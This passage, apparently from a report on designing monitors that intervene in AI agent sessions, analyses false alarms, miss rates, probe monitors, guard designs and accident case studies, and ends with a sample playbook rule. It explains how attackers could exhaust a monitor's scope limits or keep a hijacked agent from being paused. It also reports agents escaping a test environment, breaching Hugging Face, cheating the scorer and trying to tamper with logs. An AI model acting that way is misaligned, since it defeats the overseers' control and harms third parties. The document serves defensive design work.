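Both limits also restrict how often an agent can retry a forbidden action. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance of at least one success would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after twenty. The monitor's errors on similar attempts are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but unlimited retries would still be risky.

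### An independent test with far more errors

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. It covered four tasks: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The 32 requests for each task varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things the action could affect, and how risky the environment was.

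*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Machine Heart's summary of the study, reports that the sessions produced 253 actions that changed something. A Claude Opus model, with human verification, judged that 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%.

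The results differ from Anthropic's figures partly because the two tests counted different actions. Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode permits without consulting the monitor, so the monitor had no chance to stop them. The published rates imply that 51 of these edits were unauthorised, which is 44% of the misses. On the 160 actions the monitor reviewed, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-alarm rate 31.9%. The agents often edited files because the command-line tools they expected were missing, so the share of edits may be lower in a fully equipped workplace.

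The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining difference between the two results. Anthropic's 10,000 ordinary actions were mostly routine, while Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. If only one ordinary action in 80 were as ambiguous as those in Ji and colleagues' tests, and the monitor wrongly blocked 32% of those and nothing else, its overall false-alarm rate would be 0.4%. Both measurements could therefore be correct.

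The tests also defined a dangerous action differently. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had already found it objectionable. Ji and colleagues counted any change outside the authorised scope, including small ones that a user might not notice. The following table compares these miss rates with the rate from the study of 1,053 paid testers.

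| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to send out data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
| Real actions that overstepped instructions | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Ambiguous actions that the monitor reviewed | 91 | 70.3% | Ji and colleagues |
| All ambiguous actions, including file edits | 142 | 81.0% | Ji and colleagues |

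The tests used different versions of auto mode, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the misses increase as the danger depends less on the command itself and more on what the user meant. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the monitor might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the monitor had too little information about the environment.

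Two further results suggest that the monitor reacted more to signs of danger than to the limits of the user's permission. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object, but 77.6% when the request covered the widest range of objects. False alarms rose from 9.2% in low-risk environments to 34.8% in high-risk ones. The monitor therefore tended to miss precise actions on the wrong target and was more likely to block authorised actions on important systems.

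### Blocking an action and stopping a session

False alarms add up over repeated checks, so a rate that is acceptable for a single action can be much too high over a whole session. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over twenty independent checks.

Suppose each of the company's sessions contains twelve actions and its monitor, like auto mode, wrongly flags 0.4% of actions. About 470 of the 10,000 daily sessions would contain a false alarm. If the monitor only blocked the flagged action, most of those agents could try again. If it paused the session, at a cost of $1,000 each time, the company would lose about $470,000 a day to save at most $40,000.

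*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured the difference in sessions where an agent held a secret it was not allowed to share. The monitor was a *probe*, a small statistical model that reads the agent's internal activity just before the agent writes anything. Raghav set its threshold to flag 5% of steps in separate, harmless sessions.

In the final test with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of the 38 steps that leaked the secret, or 82%. It flagged only 5.5% of the steps in sessions without a leak, but those sessions had a median length of 23 steps, and 59% of them contained at least one flag. A rule that stopped the agent at the first flag would therefore have ended most of the sessions in which the agent kept the secret. If the false flags had been independent of each other, about 69% of these sessions would have contained one, but the flags tended to fall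 in the same sessions.

Raghav then chose a stricter threshold that would stop only about 5% of the sessions without a leak. At that threshold, the probe caught 26% of the leaking sessions by their first leak. This may be optimistic, because he picked the threshold on the test sessions to show the tradeoff. A threshold chosen on the training sessions stopped 29% of the sessions without a leak instead of 5%.

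Requiring agreement from a second detector that read the same input didn't help. The best combination caught nine of the 38 leaking sessions, while the probe alone caught ten. Raghav suggests a low threshold that sends a single step to a reviewer with different information, and a high threshold that stops the agent.

The probe's advantage came mostly from training on labelled examples. A commercial model that read the conversation without such training, and flagged steps at a similar rate, caught only ten of the 38 leaking steps. A simple word-counting program trained on the same examples ranked the steps almost as well as the probe. But all the sessions followed one template, so a trained detector might do worse on unfamiliar work.

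A monitor that paused even one in twenty harmless sessions would pause far too many for the company. If the monitor caught 26% of harmful sessions, the company would break even only if at most about one in 1,000 harmless sessions were paused.

Setting such a strict limit requires a lot of data. One cautious method sets the threshold at the highest score among sessions known to be harmless. By Gao's formula, 59 independent sessions give 95% confidence that no more than 5% of new harmless ones will exceed that score. For a limit of one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 sessions. It handles that many in a few hours, but people would have to confirm that they were harmless. The result would also hold only while the work stayed similar.

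Gao's experiments show that thresholds can fail on new data. Two monitors set for a false-alarm rate of 10% reached 18.7% and 20.0% when a task counted as a false alarm if any of ten attempts at it triggered one. Another monitor usually ranked dangerous attempts above safe ones (AUROC 0.92), but caught none of 38 dangerous cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms.

### When a change matters

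A rule can also block actions needlessly because it checks the wrong condition. Suppose an agent reads a customer's order and decides to issue a refund, but the order record changes before the payment goes out. The monitor should block the payment if someone has cancelled the refund, but not if someone has only corrected the customer's phone number.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with 16 kinds of operation on a database, such as deleting files and granting access. They compared three guards, all ordinary software. One blocked an action if anything in the system had changed, another if the record the agent read had changed, and the third only if the action no longer met its written safety conditions.

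None of the guards let through an unsafe change in the situations that the conditions covered. When the intervening change was harmless, the first guard blocked 100% of the actions, the second 80% and the third 0%. Agents also safely completed fewer attempts under the cruder rules when the system was busy. With 16 other programs writing to the database and 70% of them set to make harmless changes, agents safely completed 3.5% of their attempts under the first guard, 33.5% under the second and 77.8% under the third.

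The third guard protected only against dangers listed in advance. Zheng and colleagues tried five others, including a new link to a file that the agent was about to delete, and it missed all five. The two cruder guards stopped three of the five because those three happened to change the record. For the company's refunds, the monitor could check the specific conditions first and hold the payment for review after any other change to the amount or the bank account.

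A guard can also fail if it relies on evidence from the agent. In one version of the second guard, the agent supplied the version number of the record it had read. Some models wrote the wrong number, and 4.9% of all decisions led to unsafe changes. When the software kept track of the number itself, no decisions led to unsafe changes.

Agents were less likely to retry a blocked action when the block gave them more information. After a justified block, agents tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time if they were told only that the record had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy. The rate fell to 26.6% when they saw the current record, to 5.2% when they were also told that a safety condition had failed, and to 1.6% when the condition was named. These were small models in a controlled test, and more detailed explanations could also help an attacker. But an honest agent that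 is given a reason it can use should be less likely to reach a limit such as three blocks in a row.

### The same monitor with different rules

The most direct way to test whether written rules prevent overreaction would be to give one language-model monitor several sets of rules and count its unnecessary drastic interventions under each. No published experiment appears to have done this, so the case for giving such rules to monitors of AI agents rests on experience with other machines and on studies that varied something other than the rules.

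Auto mode's two stages come close to testing how the wording of an instruction affects when a monitor intervenes. Both stages use the same model, rules and record, and differ only in the final instruction. Adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the second stage's instruction also asks for reasoning, so the effect of the wording alone is unclear, and the monitor blocked a single action rather than halting the agent. Anthropic's attempts to reword the rules about consent were a more direct test, but it published no figures for them.

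*Parallax* (2026) compares two settings of one guard on 50 legitimate actions. The default setting blocked none, and the strictest blocked 18. Fourteen of those blocks came from a small language model trained to recognise malicious text, which labelled the actions as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. The two settings ran different checks but used the same instructions, and the test again involved only single actions.

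Wu and colleagues built a monitor called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the effects to a language model, and undoes the command if the model rejects it. They compared it with auto mode and five other systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge for both Caper and auto mode. In 102 tasks, a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the other systems.

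Each dangerous task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe versions, whereas monitors that judged the text tended to block both versions or neither. Observing the effects reduced both harm and false blocks, while having a model predict them reduced only harm. The method works only for actions that the system can undo, so it could test a change to a file but not a refund that has reached the bank.

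*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used software to group an agent's requests, actions and results by activity, without changing the underlying evidence. In most of the settings tested, this grouping helped eight models find decisions that a user should check. The models only pointed out these decisions and could not stop the agent.

A direct test could replay the same recorded sessions through one monitor under each set of rules, with both mild and drastic interventions available. The test would have to count missed harms as well as needless halts, since a rule that forbade every halt would otherwise score perfectly. It would also need many sessions. If each set of rules were tested on a separate sample, the test would need about 2,300 harmless sessions per set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in needless halts from 2% to 1%.

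## When restrictions prevent a needed stop

Preconditions, prohibitions and scope limits all make a monitor act less often, and they prevent some justified interventions. A critic can argue that people usually recover from a needless stop but may not recover from a catastrophe, so a monitor should act at once, even if this causes false alarms.

Each extra condition adds another chance that the monitor will fail to stop something harmful. Suppose the company with 500 agents requires five conditions to be met before its monitor pauses a session, and the test for each condition gives the right answer in 95% of harmful sessions. If the tests fail independently, all five give the right answer in only 77% of harmful sessions. The monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions, so it would pause about 70% of them.

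Checking conditions also takes time, and some harms grow while the monitor waits. If a hidden instruction passes from agent to agent and the number affected doubles every ten minutes, it reaches 16 agents after 40 minutes. The monitor can still stop them all within its limit of 25 an hour. Ten minutes later, the instruction has reached 32 agents, which is over the limit. After an hour and a half, it has reached the whole fleet.

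An attacker who knows the rules can also exploit them. The attacker could set off 25 false alarms just before the real attack to use up the hourly limit. If the monitor may not interrupt an agent that is halfway through changing an order, a hijacked agent can avoid interruption by always leaving an order half changed. If two sources must agree before the monitor acts, the attacker can prevent a stop by corrupting only one of them.

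The argument is most convincing when the harm would be done before anyone could confirm the danger. But the earlier calculations showed that a designer who considers only the worst case can justify almost any stop, so it helps to look at actual cases in which something prevented a needed stop.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which this account follows.

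The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or a very sudden change in braking. It then held back the braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver could also take control during that second. Uber called this *action suppression* and said it was added because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half. Braking hard for no reason makes such crashes more likely, although careless drivers may have caused many of the 25.

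Another rule applied once the one-second period was over. If braking at the limit could still prevent the collision, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time. It therefore never detected that she was walking across the road. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, the suppression took up one of those seconds, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

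The design relied on the driver to deal with emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the suppression began. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also cited consistent research showing that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system for failures, especially one that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

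### How much the suppression contributed

Removing only the one-second wait would probably have changed little. By the time the software recognised the emergency, it could not have prevented the crash without exceeding its braking limit. Without the wait, the other rule would have produced the same alert and gradual slowdown one second earlier.

Removing both rules would have made the impact slower. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. Immediate braking at the software's limit would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. But the software also restricted how quickly braking could increase, and with that restriction the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. These are rough calculations that ignore her movement.

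The software lost far more time before the suppression began, taking 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made this claim after it knew exactly what had gone wrong.

The most important restriction may have been that Uber's design turned off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 versions of the woman's movement. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 simulations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than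 10 mph.

Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. In track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the Volvo system also either avoided a crash dummy or slowed the car significantly. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed its radar frequency and left the Volvo system on. It also phased out the suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

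The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It accepted that a brief suppression might be reasonable in software still under development. It criticized Uber for combining the suppression with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, after removing other protections.

### The silent alarm on Deepwater Horizon

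The oil rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people. According to the rig's chief electronics technician, the crew routinely set certain gas detectors to an "inhibited" mode so that false alarms wouldn't wake people who were asleep. In this mode, the detectors still reported gas to a control panel but didn't set off the general alarm. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, an article on the maritime news site gCaptain, quotes this account from the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011).

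gCaptain points out that a detector may mistake welding smoke or steam from a shower for a real danger, and that the bridge could still see the warning. The inhibition therefore didn't hide the gas from everyone. It replaced an automatic alarm with a decision by the people on the bridge, who in a real emergency would have many other things to deal with. The investigators also found that the crew had not followed its own emergency procedures.

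It is hard to say how much harm the inhibition did. A general alarm is a signal to take cover or leave, and it doesn't shut off a well. The Coast Guard also criticised bypassed shutdown systems, poor maintenance and inadequate training. An automatic alarm might have warned some of the crew earlier, but that doesn't show it would have saved any of the eleven people who died.

### Incidents in which nobody stopped the system

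Individual accidents can't show how often a missing stop matters. In the October 2026 version of his study, Perez looked for a pattern across about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, using a protocol he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents and found no stop in roughly 970 of them (about 80%).

The analysis found that, where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, cases of informational, economic or societal harm mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system or an institution able to do so. Cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.

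Using two models from different laboratories guards against the peculiarities of either one, and fixing the protocol beforehand makes it harder to adjust the categories to suit the results. But the two models may share errors, so their agreement doesn't show that they classified the incidents correctly. An incident report may also leave out a stop that took place. It is even harder to judge whether a stop would have been possible, because the coder has to imagine events that didn't happen and already knows that harm followed.

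A collection of harmful incidents leaves out most of the harm that a stop prevented, so the 80% figure does not show that more automatic stopping would have helped. Even an excellent monitor could look useless in such a collection. If the company's monitor stopped every session it flagged, it would prevent about 657 harmful sessions a year and miss about 73. If only those 73 reached a database, 100% of the company's recorded incidents would have no stop.

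A monitor sensitive enough to catch many of those 970 incidents might also have interrupted far more harmless systems, and the incident reports contain no information about those needless stops. Cases where the authority or equipment to stop a system was missing also differ from cases where a monitor detected a danger but its own rules kept it from acting. Perez makes a good case that someone should be able to stop these systems, but whether a machine should do so without confirmation is a separate question.

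### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

The following times come from the technical report OpenAI published in August, except for the time the intrusion ended, which comes from *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's own reconstruction.

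| Time (UTC) | Event | Relative to the first confirmed breach |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff trace the activity to the test and advise that it need not stop | 2 weeks before |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and switch it off | 6 days before |
| 7 July | The tests resume after repairs | 4 days before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet by another route | 3 days before |
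| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed breach of Hugging Face | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action by the agents | 2 days 10 hours after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | 8 days 7 hours after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 8 days 13 hours after |

OpenAI began to stop the tests on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face had detected and ended it without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the agents moved through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the earlier arrangement was too slow.

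Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. But it had earlier evidence that they were getting around their restrictions, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June was correct, and no precondition kept a monitor from responding to it. The tool could not stop the test, and the people who investigated decided not to. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on human approval than against putting conditions on an automatic stop.

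OpenAI switched off the compromised service on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed the tests two days later. According to its report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet understood that the agents were using the service to communicate with each other. The agents were back on the internet within about a day, so an earlier shutdown might not have prevented the breach unless OpenAI had also waited to restart until it better understood the problem.

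Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently checked part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July, so the descriptions of the alerts on 27 June and 19 July come from the company's own report.

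Their findings support the warning that agents can exploit known limits. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the automatic scorer and also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

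A needless intervention also hindered the emergency response to the attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the agents' activity with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers. Letting every monitor block more freely would have made this problem worse.

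### Requiring less evidence for greater dangers

One way to answer the critic is to relax the conditions for a stop as the possible harm grows. The cooling-flow trips in nuclear reactors do this, and so did the defibrillator settings that waited less at higher heart rates. Uber's rules did the opposite. The software delayed braking only in emergencies and withheld hard braking only when a crash was otherwise certain.

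Relaxing the conditions in an emergency would have helped only a little in Tempe, because the software recognised the emergency so late. A monitor can't adjust its rules to a danger it has misjudged, so the designer also needs a rule for uncertainty, such as treating any unidentified object moving towards the car's lane as a person until the sensors show otherwise.

On Deepwater Horizon, a graduated rule could have sounded the general alarm automatically only when several detectors were triggered together, so that a single detector near a shower wouldn't wake the crew. This would have prevented many false alarms without leaving the decision entirely to the bridge. It would still have failed if gas had reached only one detector.

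In the OpenAI case, the choice of signal would have mattered as much as the threshold. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. But the purpose of the test was hacking, so those safeguards would also have flagged legitimate attempts. A better signal would have been evidence that an agent had left its permitted environment, which the test did not require. OpenAI could set a low threshold for that signal without stopping every hacking test. The threshold should depend on what the agents could do next, because on 27 June they had not yet caused any known harm outside the company.

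### Slowing down while checking

A monitor can also take a mild, reversible action while it gathers evidence, and the Tempe recordings show how much the timing matters. The car's laser sensor registered an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact. If the car had started to brake then at 2 metres per second squared, about as gently as for an ordinary traffic light, it would have almost stopped by the time it reached the woman. If it had started the same braking when the suppression began, the impact speed would have been only one or two miles an hour lower.

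However, braking early would have had drawbacks. At 5.2 seconds the object was outside the car's lane, and a car that slowed for every unidentified object beside the road would slow very often. The designer would have to test whether these small delays and the risk of rear-end crashes were acceptable.

A mild action also has to lead to something stronger if the danger continues. The inhibited detectors on Deepwater Horizon gave a mild response by showing a warning on a panel, but they could do nothing more on their own. A better rule might have been to sound the general alarm if nobody on the bridge dealt with the warning within a set time.

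OpenAI could have paused the test on 27 June and cut the agents' network connections while it investigated. A pause would have delayed research but probably done little other damage, since staff could run the test again. The company accepted a two-day interruption in July, which suggests it could have accepted a few hours in June. Because a needless stop would have done so little harm, the break-even rule supports pausing even if the alarm is probably false.

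### A time limit on confirmation

After the attack, OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for checking severe alerts about its agents. If the teams it pages cannot establish in that time that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, before this rule existed, the test continued after staff had traced the alert to it.

If this rule had applied on 19 July, a page at 12:03 would have led to a pause by 12:33, about five hours before OpenAI began to stop the tests. The agents gained further access to the company's internal systems during those five hours. The rule would also have required a pause on 27 June, because the activity was real and nobody could have shown otherwise.

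OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If so, a 30-minute check would have left plenty of time. But the estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI is judging its improved monitor on an incident it already knows about.

A pause half an hour after the first warning would have been less useful if that warning had come only with the breach. The agents shared stolen credentials with each other 26 minutes after the breach, so the pause would have come too late to prevent that, though it could have prevented most of the following two and a half days of intrusion.

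The rule also needs people to respond, and in August OpenAI was still building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page. The rule would also work poorly for frequent, weak alarms. If the company with 500 agents gave its single reviewer 30 minutes to clear each of the 52 daily alarms, about 11 a day would miss the deadline because of the queue, and nearly all the sessions paused as a result would be harmless.

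Uber's software also had a time limit, and it worked as designed. The wait ended after one second, but only 0.2 seconds then remained before the crash, and the action that followed was too weak to matter. A designer should set the limit by working backwards from the moment of harm, leaving enough time for the intervention to take effect. If no time is left for a check, the monitor has to act on the evidence it already has.

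## Writing the playbook

A playbook is the written set of triggers, preconditions, prohibitions, permitted actions and escalation steps that a monitor follows. Giving every rule the same fields makes the playbook easier to check, because a reviewer can immediately see when a rule lacks a time limit or a person responsible for it.

| Field | What the rule states |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The signal that makes the monitor consult the rule |
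| Preconditions | What else must be true before it acts |
| Permitted action | The intervention it may carry out, step by step |
| Prohibitions | What it may not do, even while carrying out that intervention |
| Scope limit | How many systems it may act on, and how often |
| Duration | How long the intervention lasts if nobody ends it |
| Escalation and default | Whom it contacts, how soon, and what happens if nobody answers |
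| Undo step | How to reverse the intervention, and who may do so |
| Record | What evidence the software keeps, and where |
| Owner and review date | Who answers for the rule, and when someone must look at it again |

### A complete rule for the 500 agents

The company's rule uses evidence from the monitor, which reads the session, and from a records check, which compares the action with payment records, login history and a list of planned changes. A separate program, the session controller, carries out the holds and pauses and keeps the count for the scope limit.

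```
RULE PAUSE-1
Purpose: stop a session that may be stealing money or leaking records

TRIGGER
  The monitor flags an action in session S.
  Hold that action and let the rest of S continue.

The monitor may pause S only if the records check also flags the action, S is still running, and no employee has approved the action. If the records check clears the action, the monitor releases it and stops there. If the records check gives no answer within 60 seconds, the monitor keeps the hold and goes to the playbook's escalation section.

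PERMITTED ACTION
  1. Prevent S from starting new payments or data transfers.
  2. Wait until S has no payment in progress.
  3. Save the state of S and pause it.

PROHIBITIONS
  Never interrupt a payment in progress.
  Never delete or alter a customer's records.
  Never change this rule.

Under the playbook's scope limit, the monitor may stop no more than 25 agents in any hour and have no more than 50 stopped at one time. A paused session counts as one stopped agent. At either limit, the monitor must still hold flagged actions, but it may not pause anything more without the duty manager's approval.

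DURATION
  12 hours. Then cancel the held action, close S,
    and pass the customer to an employee.

Under ESCALATION AND DEFAULT, the monitor immediately sends the evidence to the reviewer on duty. It calls the duty manager after 15 minutes without an answer, or at a scope limit. If nobody answers, the hold or pause stays in place until DURATION ends.

UNDO
  The reviewer or duty manager may resume S.
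  Check first that the order and the account have not changed.
  Keep the saved state for 30 days in case S was closed by mistake.

The record should include the evidence from both checks, all times, the person's answer, and what the session turned out to be doing. It should be stored where the monitor cannot edit it.

OWNER AND REVIEW
  Head of payments. Review on 1 April 2027, after any change
    to the agents' model, and after any serious mistake.
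```

A payment is in progress from when the payment system accepts it until that system reports success or failure. A refund on hold has not started, so the monitor can keep holding it without breaking the prohibition. The first step of the permitted action prevents a hijacked agent from avoiding the pause indefinitely by starting one payment after another.

If the monitor is a language model, its judgement decides only whether an action gets a flag. Ordinary software can test every other line.

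### Three cases

In a real theft, an agent follows a hidden instruction at 2:10 a.m. and requests a $4,800 refund to a new bank account. It has already started a $900 payment to the same account. The monitor flags the larger refund, and the session controller holds it. A few seconds later, the records check finds no matching order. The controller blocks new payments, lets the $900 payment finish, and pauses the session. Neither the reviewer nor the duty manager answers, so the session stays paused until morning, when the reviewer cancels the refund and asks the bank to return the $900.

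The prohibition may therefore have cost the company $900. If the records check had missed the theft, as it does with one real alarm in ten, the software would have released the $4,800 and the prohibition would have cost more.

Suppose an employee corrects a price, and agents start a harmless bulk update of thousands of orders. The monitor flags sessions run by 40 agents. If the employee put the correction on the list of planned changes, the records check clears all 40 within seconds and nobody notices the holds.

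If the employee forgot, both checks will probably be wrong about every session for the same reason. The controller pauses 25 sessions, reaches the hourly limit and calls the duty manager, while the other 15 sessions continue with one action on hold. At the earlier prices of $1,000 per needless pause and $50 per needless block, the mistake costs about $26,000. The duty manager can resume all the sessions with one decision.

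Suppose a bad update makes the monitor flag every session, about 417 an hour. The records check still works, but it wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, so the controller pauses about 21 sessions an hour, just under the limit of 25. The rule would treat each pause as a separate case, and the fault could continue for almost two and a half hours before it reached the second limit, 50 agents paused at one time, which brings in the duty manager.

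The rule should also require a call to the duty manager if the monitor flags more than 20 sessions in an hour, about ten times the usual number. During the fault, the call would have gone out after about three minutes, when the controller had paused only one or two sessions.

If the records check failed at the same time, the controller would pause 25 sessions within four minutes. It would also hold an action in each of the other 392 sessions that hour, which would cost nearly $20,000. A single hold is mild, but holds in every session disrupt the whole business. The company may want to limit holds too, although any limit would let some flagged payments through.

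### The ideal in runtime enforcement

Computer scientists who study *runtime enforcement*, the use of one program to keep another within a policy while it runs, have a precise description of a perfect monitor. Let x be the sequence of actions that an agent attempts and M(x) the sequence that actually takes effect under the monitor. The monitor should meet two conditions:

- *Soundness*: M(x) complies with the policy, whatever x is.
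- *Transparency*: if x already complies, M(x) is the same as x.

A monitor is sound if it misses no violations and transparent if it never intervenes needlessly. One that blocks everything is sound under most policies but not transparent, and the opposite is true of one that does nothing.

Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor whose only power is to halt a program can enforce a policy only if there is a definite step at which the program breaks it, so that the monitor can halt the program just before. "Never pay an unapproved account" has such a step, but "Finish every order change that you start" does not, because an unfinished change might still be finished later, and halting the agent partway through would itself break the policy.

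Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors that can also hold back actions and insert new ones, which lets them enforce more policies. For example, a monitor could hold a refund until the agent supplies the required order number, then release both. But this works only if the agent and the customer can wait and the monitor still controls the action.

The theory also assumes that the policy can sort every sequence of visible actions into compliant and non-compliant. "No theft" can't do this because an honest refund and a fraudulent one may look identical in all the company's records. The monitor has to treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. "No refund without a matching order" meets the requirement, and the company could enforce it perfectly, but it would block some legitimate goodwill payments and allow thefts that use a real order. Writing a more exact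 policy can reduce the monitor's uncertainty, but the policy may no longer match what the company wants to prevent.

### Conflicts between rules

OASIS, a software standards organisation, defines several ways to settle conflicts between rules in XACML, its standard for controlling access to data. Under "deny-overrides", one applicable refusal outweighs any number of permissions. Under "first-applicable", the software uses the first rule in the list that applies, so reordering the rules can change the result.

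A monitor's playbook has to specify whether a failure blocks the agent's action or the monitor's pause. Claude Code blocks the agent's action if its monitor returns no usable verdict. If PAUSE-1 fails to load, a designer might want to block the monitor's pause instead. Both designs count as failing safe, but only the first stops the agent.

The company could use this order of priority:

1. Absolute prohibitions on the monitor, which no instruction to it can override.
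2. Instructions from an employee with authority over the session.
3. Scope limits and prohibitions that depend on circumstances.
4. Rules that permit or require an intervention. If several apply, the monitor uses the mildest one that would prevent the harm.

Prohibitions on the monitor's actions can't conflict with each other, because the monitor can obey them all by doing nothing. Conflicts arise when a rule requires the monitor to act. Suppose a second rule requires it to cut off any transfer of customer records, and an agent puts one customer's records in the reference field of another customer's payment. The monitor would then have to interrupt the payment, which PAUSE-1 forbids. Under the order above, the prohibition takes priority, so the records leak. The company could avoid the conflict by inspecting each payment before it starts.

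When no rule fits, the monitor should not invent an intervention, because nobody has worked out what it would do to the system. The monitor could instead hold a single action that can't be undone, such as a payment, and ask a person, while letting reversible actions continue and reporting them. This fallback will miss some new kinds of attack, particularly those made up of many reversible steps.

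Exceptions can add up until a rule covers little. If 20 independent exceptions each exempt 5% of sessions, the rule covers only 36% of sessions. Each exception should name the agents and actions it covers, the person who approved it, and the date it expires. The price correction could have a two-hour exception for changes to one product's price, and refunds would stay under the rule. The inhibited gas detectors on Deepwater Horizon show the danger of an exception that becomes routine. If employees keep renewing an exception, the owner should rewrite the rule.

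### AIR's rules for agent incidents

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a much shorter kind of rule. Each rule has a trigger (the agent's use of a particular tool), a check, and a remedy. One rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. The check is whether the code has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and look for others. The check and the remedy are in ordinary English, and the agent itself interprets them.

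AIR acts after each step. If the agent decides that an incident has occurred, it carries out the remedy and abandons its task. It then writes a second rule, which blocks similar plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 agents that wrote code, did chores in a simulated home, or used a web browser. AIR's success rates for detecting incidents, repairing the damage, and preventing a repeat were all above 90%. But in 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, the damage was irreversible, so AIR could not attempt a repair.

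Writing the remedy down in advance helped. In the simulated home, agents repaired 92% of incidents when they had a written remedy and 81% when they had to devise their own. In the browser, the figures were 98% and 77%. The rules that AIR wrote after incidents also seemed to work. Over three rounds of the same 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0. Xiao and colleagues did not count how many harmless plans the new rules blocked in these rounds, so it is unclear how much useful work the agents lost.

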